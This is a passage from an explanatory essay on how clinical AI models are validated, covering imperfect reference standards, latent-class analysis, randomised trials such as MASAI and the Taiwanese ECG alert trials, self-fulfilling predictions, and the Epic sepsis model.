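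A random sample would narrow the range considerably. If the team scanned 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged patients and found disease in 50, the number missed would probably be between 2,900 and 5,000. If the flagged patients include 4,300 true cases, sensitivity would be between 46% and 59%. To check the 4,300, the team would also need to scan a random sample of the flagged patients who haven't been scanned. An echocardiogram is safe and painless, so the ethical obstacle is much smaller than for a prostate biopsy. Elias's objection to the cost of scanning everyone with an abnormal ECG doesn't apply to a sample of this size.

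### Waiting for the disease, or examining tissue

When no quick test exists, researchers can wait to see who falls ill. This worked for the REDMOD pancreatic-cancer study because the cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years. Follow-up can also change whether a flag counts as an error, as it may have done for the "false positives" that Segar and colleagues tracked. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports a similar pattern for a Mayo Clinic ECG model. Over 15 years, the patients it had wrongly flagged for aortic stenosis developed the disease at about twice the rate of those it had correctly cleared.

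Developers may be tempted to count a flag as correct whether the patient has the disease now or develops it within 15 years, because few flags would then count as wrong. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance whether the model is meant to detect present disease or predict future disease, and then scoring it only on that task.

Some studies use follow-up for patients who don't have the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a large American study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers counted a year without evidence of a clot as proof that there had been none. A small clot that dissolved by itself would have gone unrecorded. Using different standards for different patients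 can bias the results in either direction, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. Follow-up is also unreliable when doctors treat the patient in the meantime, since the treatment may prevent the illness the model predicted.

Tissue is often the strongest evidence for cancer, because a pathologist can look at the cells. But a needle can miss a small tumour, and doctors seldom take tissue from people who seem well, so verification bias can be severe. An autopsy lets pathologists examine a whole organ at no risk to the patient. But it covers only people who have died, usually with a family's consent, and it shows the organ as it was at death, which may be years after the scan that the AI read.

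### The patient's own report

Patients are a better source on their own pain than any expert, and this can matter a great deal in knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause could be something outside the knee, such as stress, or it could be damage inside the knee that the grades don't capture.

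In 2021 a team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tested these explanations by training a model to predict pain from the X-ray alone. The model was trained mainly to predict each patient's own score on a 100-point pain questionnaire. The team added the radiologists' grades as a secondary target to steer the model towards medically relevant features. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 X-ray observations and tested it on 11,320 more from 1,295 other patients.

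Among the test patients, the average pain score was 10.6 points worse for Black patients than for the rest. After the team adjusted for the radiologists' grades, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained only 9% of it. Adjusting for the model's score instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score explained 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the grades left out. Training and judging a model only on how well it reproduced the grades would not have rewarded it for finding those signs.

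The model's score predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups, so it was not relying solely on recognising race from the X-ray, as other imaging models have done, and predicting more pain for Black patients. That would have shrunk the gap without revealing anything about the knee. The team also trained a version without any Black patients. It could not learn that Black patients report more pain, yet it still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much, on average. The extra benefit could come from training on a wider range of knees, though race recognition might account for some of it.

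The model's score also predicted later pain. Among patients with the same current pain, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had about 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned how people fill in questionnaires.

Still, the model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the team could not identify the features it was using. They calculated that using the model's score in place of the grades would double the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for a knee replacement, from 11% to 22%. But the X-rays and pain scores can't show whether those patients would have less pain after the operation, so the study can't establish who should have surgery.

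### Combining several imperfect tests

When no single test is good enough, researchers may combine several under a fixed rule, called a composite reference standard. Suppose two tests each detect 80% of sick people and clear 95% of healthy people, with independent errors. If one positive result is enough to count someone as sick, the rule detects 96% of sick people but clears only 90% of healthy people. If both results must be positive, it clears almevery healthy person but detects only 64% of sick people. An AI's apparent accuracy can therefore change with the rule, even though its outputs stay the same. If the rule includes a test that the AI also uses as an input, some agreement between the AI and the standard is guaranteed.

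The word "composite" can also describe a target that bundles several diseases. EchoNext's main output is an example, since a patient counts as positive if they have any of 11 heart abnormalities. Among the patients Otabor and colleagues studied, 47% had at least one of these, although no single abnormality affected more than 22%. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* notes that bundling raises the prevalence and the positive predictive value. Bundling makes practical sense when the next step is an echocardiogram, which can check for all of these problems at once.

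Bundling can also hide a model's weak points. The most common abnormality in that group, a thickened heart wall, was also the one EchoNext-Mini detected least well. The model ranked a patient with a thick wall above one without it 68% of the time, compared with 84% for poor function of the right side of the heart. So a hospital told that three-quarters of flagged and scanned patients had structural heart disease still doesn't know how many had a failing valve and how many had a wall slightly thicker than normal.

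Latent-class models dispense with a reference standard altogether. They treat each patient's true condition as hidden and try to infer the accuracy of the tests from how often they agree. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains a widely used version by the statisticians Hui and Walter, which needs two tests and two populations in which the disease is not equally common. If *p* is the prevalence in one population, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test, the share testing positive on both is:

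P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ × *p* + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − *p*)

Similar equations cover the other three combinations of results. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and two populations supply six. Six numbers are just enough to solve for the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences), with none left over to check the assumptions.

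The most important assumption is that, among people who have the disease, a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, and the same goes for false alarms among healthy people. When this is false, tests can appear more accurate than they are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and two tests each detect 160 of them and never raise a false alarm. If the tests miss patients independently, 128 patients will test positive on both. An analyst can see that the first test caught 128 of the second test's 160 positives and correctly infer that its sensitivity is 80%. But if both tests miss the same 40 patients, perhaps because their disease is mild, the tests will agree on every patient, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that both have a sensitivity of 100% and that only 160 people are ill.

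*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that shared errors are common, because tests may measure the same substance in the body or may all work less well in some stages of a disease. In clinical AI, errors can also be shared because a model trained on experts' labels can learn the experts' mistakes. If an analyst treats the model and the experts as two independent tests, both will look more accurate than they are.

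Analysts can add a term for the shared errors, but this adds unknowns. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) examines a case where the data then no longer determine a unique answer. Its method works around this by limiting how many unknowns the model has to estimate, but the analyst still needs outside knowledge to judge whether the result is believable.

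The Hui and Walter method also assumes that each test works equally well in both populations. That assumption is doubtful for an AI like EchoNext-Mini, which ranked patients under 65 somewhat better than those over 80. Latent-class models are most believable when the tests work in very different ways, as a blood test and a scan do.

### Diagnoses with no settled answer

The methods so far assume that a good enough test would reveal the right answer. For early melanoma, a skin cancer, it is hard to say what that test would be. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* calls a pathologist's reading of the tissue under a microscope the gold standard, but also "a subjective medical art". Pathologists mostly agree about ordinary moles and advanced melanomas, but they have much more trouble telling a severely abnormal mole from a thin, early melanoma. *Melanoma Diagnosis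 in the Mihm Era* reports 50% agreement on this distinction in one of the M-Path studies, an American series on how pathologists read skin biopsies.

Differences in the samples do not fully explain these disagreements. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes how the M-Path researchers had pathologists read the same glass slides, then reread them at least eight months later. A model that perfectly reproduced one pathologist's answers could still disagree with a colleague's about half the time on the hardest cases.

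Other studies of diagnostic agreement had mixed results. At one referral centre, two experienced skin pathologists re-examined 121 lesions and differed from the original diagnosis in 56% of them, according to *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*. Difficult lesions may have been more likely to reach the centre, which would exaggerate the problem. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a more encouraging test, in which 16 melanoma specialists classified 48 lesions. Their agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This suggests that specialists share a convention fairly closely, but it doesn't show that the convention separates dangerous lesions from harmless ones.

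Diagnostic conventions also change. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read lesions from 20 years earlier without seeing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions once called abnormal moles. A model trained to reproduce the old diagnoses would have got many of these wrong by the later standard.

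Some of the extra melanomas may be overdiagnosed, meaning they are real abnormalities that would never have harmed the patient. Follow-up can't easily show which ones, because doctors usually remove a suspicious lesion before anyone can see what it would have done. If the patient stays well afterwards, either the treatment worked or the lesion was harmless.

When pathologists disagree about whether a lesion is melanoma, validation can show how well an AI predicts the diagnosis of a particular group of pathologists at a particular time. Developers could make the AI more useful by training it to estimate what share of pathologists would call the lesion melanoma. A doctor who saw "55%" would at least know that the case was disputed, which a plain "melanoma" would hide. Researchers could check the calibration of these estimates by showing the same slides to a large panel of pathologists.

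Molecular markers may eventually help classify the borderline cases. But if researchers choose a marker because it matches pathologists' diagnoses, it will reproduce the same convention. To improve on that convention, they would have to compare the marker with something else, such as whether the cancer had already spread when the lesion was removed.

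## What do trials on patients show that accuracy studies cannot?

When pathologists disagree about whether a lesion is melanoma, nobody can mark an AI's answer right or wrong. A randomised trial can still show whether patients do better when their doctors use the AI, because researchers can compare patients' outcomes without judging any single output. They assign patients to two groups by chance, give doctors the AI's output for only one group, and record how patients in both groups fare. In a large trial, chance makes the groups similar in age, illness and other respects, including those nobody recorded. If fewer people die in the AI group, and the difference is too large to be likely by chance, using the AI probably saved lives.

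Trials on patients need an outcome they can count the same way in both groups. Deaths meet this condition, but new diagnoses meet it less well because an AI that prompts more tests will find more disease, whether or not finding it helps anyone.

A trial also tests whether doctors notice the AI's flag and act on it, and whether the treatment works. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes TRICORDER, a trial in 205 British general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients. About half the practices received a stethoscope with algorithms for detecting heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that the technology worked well but did not significantly increase the number of heart failure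 diagnoses. One likely reason is that doctors seldom used the stethoscopes. The practices that had them recorded 12,725 examinations with them in a year, or two or three per practice each week.

The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that early news reports of the device's success relied on a conference presentation. Patients examined with the stethoscope received more diagnoses, but doctors may have used it when they already suspected heart disease. Comparing all the patients in randomly chosen practices avoids this problem.

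### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in a national screening programme where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. If the AI gave a low score to an examination that showed cancer and the single radiologist missed it too, nobody would know until the cancer was found some other way.

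*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines that paper's figures with the detection and workload results from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

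| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

An earlier safety check on the first 80,033 women gave a less clear result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

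The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that surface between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They serve as a delayed count of what the readers missed. This count doesn't rely on a radiologist's or an AI's judgment about who had cancer, because the disease eventually became apparent.

The count of interval cancers also includes cancers that grew after the screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women (69%), the radiologists saw no abnormality even in hindsight. Some of those tumours may have been too faint for a human to see, and others may not have existed yet. In a randomised trial, new tumours should be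 about equally common in both groups, so they don't favour either one, but they make a real improvement harder to detect. If two-thirds of interval cancers were unavoidable, even a perfect reader could lower the rate by only a third.

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, allowing at most a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited AI-assisted screening with a 12% reduction, but the trial does not establish this, because chance could easily explain the difference between about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. Matching double reading with 44% less work is still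 a substantial achievement.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Women with clear mammograms had no definitive test, so sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. In the AI group, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. If the AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. So about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if all the extra cancers were harmless.

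### Heart tracings and deaths

Three randomised trials have tested ECG models that screen for a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pools the American EAGLE trial, a Nigerian trial and a Taiwanese trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports another Taiwanese trial, which tested a model that predicts death.

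| Trial | Patients | Model predicts | Follow-up | Result with AI and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, United States | 22,641, mostly outpatients | Low ejection fraction | 90 days | New diagnoses: 2.1% and 1.6% |
| Nigerian trial | 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women | Low ejection fraction | Up to 18 months | New diagnoses: 4.1% and 2.0% |
| Tsai and colleagues, Taiwan | 13,631 hospital patients | Low ejection fraction | 30 days | New diagnoses: 1.5% and 1.1%; deaths: 4.3% and 4.5% |
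| Lin and colleagues, Taiwan | 15,965 hospital patients | Death | 90 days | Deaths: 3.6% and 4.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues estimated that AI screening raised new diagnoses of low ejection fraction by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients screened. They rate the certainty of this estimate as high in the text but low in their summary of the evidence. The lower rating seems more reasonable because doctors knew which patients had AI results, and every woman in the Nigerian trial's AI group was given an echocardiogram. Extra scans alone could explain why that group had twice as many diagnoses.

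The other two trials are more persuasive because doctors ordered about as many echocardiograms with the AI as without it, yet found more disease. Among patients the Taiwanese model rated as high-risk, 79 of 231 scans (34%) showed a low ejection fraction when doctors saw the alert, compared with 50 of 248 (20%) when they didn't. Knowing about an alert might have influenced whoever measured the ejection fraction, but that would mainly have moved borderline readings below the 50% cut-off, and most of the extra diagnoses were in patients with readings between 31% and 40%. Doctors who saw the alerts also consulted cardiologists more often, which may have helped them choose whom to scan.

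Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths, but their trial had little chance of finding one. The alerts led to about 28 extra diagnoses, while roughly 300 people died in each group. Even if treatment had saved three of those 28 patients within the month, deaths would have fallen by only 1%. Drugs for a weak heart also take months or years to produce much of their benefit. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* cites an economic analysis of EAGLE that put the cost at $27,858 per year of healthy life gained. A trial with 90 days of follow-up can't measure such a gain, so the analysis must have relied on assumptions about the benefits of early treatment.

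In the mortality trial, a model estimated each patient's risk of dying from an ECG and alerted the doctor if the score was in the range of the top 5% of the general patient population. About 10% of patients in the trial's hospital and emergency wards scored that high. Deaths within 90 days fell by 17% overall and by 31% among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care.

Doctors could not have checked these alerts by looking at the tracing, but the trial could still measure their benefit. The same review shows a heat map for one such prediction, which highlights the main spike of the heartbeat but gives a cardiologist no usable reason for concern.

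Only high-risk patients triggered the alerts, so a benefit concentrated in that group is what one would expect if the alerts worked. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman et al., 2026) mentions this concentration as a caution, but a large benefit among the other patients would have been more suspicious.

There are better reasons for caution. The data were compatible with a reduction in deaths of anywhere from 1% to 30%. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the other group. That is a reduction of more than nine in ten, which extra monitoring is unlikely to achieve. The figure probably rests on about 20 deaths in all, so chance must have exaggerated it. Several of the researchers may profit if the software is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A second trial by an independent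 team would be valuable.

The two Taiwanese trials came from overlapping research teams and each recorded about 600 deaths, so the number of deaths doesn't explain their different results. The difference more likely comes from what the alerts prompted doctors to do. The low-ejection-fraction alerts led at most to a scan and then slow-acting treatment for a few dozen extra people. The mortality alerts identified patients who might die within weeks but could still benefit from closer attention. Researchers also followed patients in the mortality-alert trial for three times as long. Chance may also have played a part, since the two trials' ranges of plausible effects overlap.

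### Finding disease earlier, or finding too much

Earlier diagnosis can make survival look longer even when nobody lives longer. Suppose a man develops symptoms of cancer at 67, is diagnosed that year and dies at 70. If an AI had found the same cancer at 64 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but his survival after diagnosis would have been six years instead of three. This distortion, called lead-time bias, would affect any study that measured survival from the date of an AI's flag. A patient whose pancreatic cancer REDMOD flagged 475 days early would seem to gain 475 days of life. A randomised trial avoids the bias by counting deaths in both groups from the day patients are assigned to them.

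Overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless disease, distorts survival rates in another way. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people whom researchers follow for the rest of their lives.

| | Usual care | AI screening |
|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed with the cancer | 20 | 30 |
| Deaths from the cancer | 10 | 10 |
| Share of diagnosed people who don't die of it | 50% | 67% |

The survival rate rises from 50% to 67% because the AI has found ten additional cancers that would never have caused harm. It has prevented no deaths, and ten people have had treatment they didn't need.

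Because random assignment made the groups alike, researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by subtracting one group's 20 diagnoses from the other's 30, which leaves ten. They can't tell which ten people were overdiagnosed. The ten who died of the cancer were not, and of the 20 who survived, half were overdiagnosed and half had a dangerous cancer that treatment cured. Treatment makes the two kinds impossible to tell apart, as removal does with suspicious skin lesions.

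Subtracting the standard group's cancer count from the AI group's measures overdiagnosis only after a long follow-up, because early on the difference also includes cancers that would surface later in the standard group. MASAI is still at this stage. Its screening and interval cancers total 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the standard group, an excess of about 1.2. If the AI simply found dangerous cancers sooner, the standard group's count should catch up at later screenings. If it never does, the excess is overdiagnosis. But the comparison will no longer work if Sweden starts using AI for everyone, because AI will then find extra cancers in the standard group too. Even a perfect comparison would show only the overdiagnosis that AI added, since both groups had mammograms.

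The European panel thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that most were invasive, since cancers that have not invaded the surrounding tissue are more likely to be harmless. Their small size and lack of spread are less informative, because a harmless cancer and a dangerous one caught early would both look like that.

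### How few devices have had such trials

Most medical AI enters use without evidence from trials on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, their August 2026 review for *PLOS Digital Health*, Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, and only three had been tested on patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

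ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) reports that 28 of the 34 trials used diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health as their main outcome, and three measured things like the speed of work. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup.

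Many of these devices lack trials on patients, mainly because the law seldom requires them. Most reached the market through a route that requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and trials are expensive. ASCO AI in Oncology notes that the missing evidence does not mean these devices are unsafe or ineffective. Some do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ, for which a trial counting deaths would be excessive. The missing evidence matters more for software that detects disease no clinician can see, because clinicians can't make up for it with their own judgement.

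Even among published trials, few measured deaths as the main outcome. When the Taiwanese mortality trial appeared, the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had done so. Two years later, Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI advice in general adult medicine and found that the Taiwanese trial was still the only randomised one with that main outcome. Three other studies reported fewer deaths, but they didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could explain the results.

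### Rare harms, slow answers and new versions

Trials are poor at detecting small or rare harms. If AI-supported reading raised the rate of interval cancers by 10%, from 1.76 to about 1.94 per 1,000 women, a trial would need more than 900,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is about 17 times as many as MASAI had. An AI that consistently missed one unusual type of tumour could harm a few women in every 100,000 and still do well in any trial researchers could realistically run.

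Another difficulty is that outcomes can take years to appear. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026, and differences in breast cancer deaths would take even longer to show. Researchers can sometimes save time by combining an accuracy study with a separate trial of the treatment. For aortic stenosis, Abbaoui and colleagues point to EARLY-TAVR, a trial in which patients without symptoms did better with early valve treatment than with monitoring. An AI that finds such patients sooner might therefore help them. This is plausible, but the patients an AI finds may have milder disease than those in the treatment trial and may benefit less.

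Developers may also replace the software before a trial's results arrive. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share barely changed for interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%. In a programme run like MASAI, the newer version would send more of the visible cancers to two radiologists but would probably do little for the cancers that surface later.

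A comparison like this is quick and gives some reason to expect that MASAI's results still apply. It can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, such as whether they would look less carefully at mammograms that a better program had rated as low-risk. Repeating a five-year trial for every version is impractical, so hospitals need faster ways to test updates on patients, such as withholding a random share of a model's alerts.

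## What happens when acting on a prediction erases the evidence?

Withholding a random share of alerts also helps when treatment changes the outcomes used to judge a model. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as about to deteriorate, and all 100 would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all of them and prevent 80 from deteriorating. The records then contain 100 alerts and 20 deteriorations, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20%, although every alert was correct.

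A bad model could leave the same records. It might flag 100 patients when only 20 were ever in danger, and the treatment might help none of them. The doctors on the ward couldn't tell the difference either, because a patient who stays well after treatment looks the same whether or not the danger was real.

Researchers call a model a "victim of its own success" when acting on its predictions prevents the outcomes it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure does not fall, the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

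Retraining can turn this apparent error into a real one. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to lower their risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. If developers retrained the score on those women's outcomes, it would link high-risk features with a low rate of illness. Doctors might then stop giving aspirin to the women who need it most.

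Repeated retraining can settle on a prediction that is accurate but bad for the patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A retrained score might settle at 30%, prompting a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is then correct, but the patient's risk is three times what it would have been with full treatment.

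### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also look accurate because doctors' responses to it harm patients. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients in intensive care will die, and doctors withdraw life support from all of them. All 100 die, so the records show a positive predictive value of 100%. If 30 of them would have lived with continued care, no one could tell from the records. Testing the model on older records may not help, because doctors may have withdrawn care from similar patients in the past.

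*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can keep good accuracy while acting on its predictions harms patients. In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people who were benefiting from it. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers.

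| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Alive at six months if everyone has radiotherapy | 300 | 200 |
| Alive at six months if only the slow-growing group has it | 300 | 100 |

The new policy causes 100 additional deaths within six months, yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a better score to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

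A falling AUC can be a sign that a model is helping patients, for the same reason. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the model separates the groups less well. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy had dropped would lose a tool that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

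| Whom doctors treat once they have the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Few real hospitals fit these assumptions, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and the mix of patients changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend using the table to test new models, but it does show that a hospital can't tell from the AUC alone whether a model helps or harms patients.

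Calibration is a better clue, though it can also mislead. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of people with fast-growing tumours will survive six months, but only 20% do under the new policy. That gap should be investigated. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after release only if using it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital that requires calibration to stay the same will therefore accept only models that have no effect on patients' outcomes.

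### When only some patients have an outcome

Doctors' decisions also determine which outcomes anyone records. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and verification bias is one form of it. If a doctor sends a patient with chest pain home without a test, the records can't show what the test would have found. If a model rates this patient as high-risk, either the model or the doctor could be wrong. The doctor may also have noticed something reassuring and not recorded it.

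In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) made progress on this question for heart attacks. They trained a model to predict patients' risk, looked for cases where emergency doctors' testing decisions didn't match its predictions, and used the patients' later outcomes to judge whether the doctors or the model had been right. An untested patient has no test result, but a later heart attack or death still appears in the records. If the doctors had good private reasons for not testing patients the model rated high-risk, those patients should have done well.

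Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors failed to test predictably high-risk patients who went on to suffer serious harm. The doctors also tested many low-risk patients who gained nothing from it. Overtesting is easier to establish than undertesting because the overtested patients have test results.

Later deaths alone would be weak evidence of a missed heart attack, since high-risk patients are often frail and may die of something that no heart test would have caught. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared emergency department shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. If the patients who arrive on different shifts are similar, this comparison works somewhat like a randomised trial of testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that it supported their findings, and they suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms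 such as chest pain.

The method needs an outcome that appears in the records whether or not a doctor ordered the test, and researchers have to choose that outcome. In the lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) points out that an AI predicts a particular variable in the data, which may not be the blocked artery that doctors care about. The variable could be the level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, or a change on the ECG. A model can predict either one well and still miss some patients who need treatment.

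### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is harder still, because doctors' actions can affect a model's inputs, its alerts and the definition of the disease. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63, far below what Epic had claimed. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the alerts were right.

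Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) notes that Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care, while the Michigan team used diagnostic criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise because it rested on billing codes. The Michigan team had the better case, because if sepsis means whatever doctors treated and billed as sepsis, a correct alert about a case they overlooked counts as a false alarm.

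Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in 77,582 hospital stays. They scored the model on all its predictions, then on those it made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they excluded predictions made after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which might mean the doctor already suspected sepsis.

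| Predictions included | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The result in the last row is no better than guessing, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, which means many of the model's seemingly early predictions came after doctors already suspected sepsis.

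The 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay, and patients without sepsis probably had more time to reach a high one. The model also had less information early in a stay. A simpler model that ignored doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same test, so losing clues from doctors explains only part of the drop. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits for patients.

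Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, for predictions that came before the doctors' own orders. This is a large improvement on the first version, whose poor results are now mainly of historical interest, although more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version in August 2025. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the new version's alerts were right.

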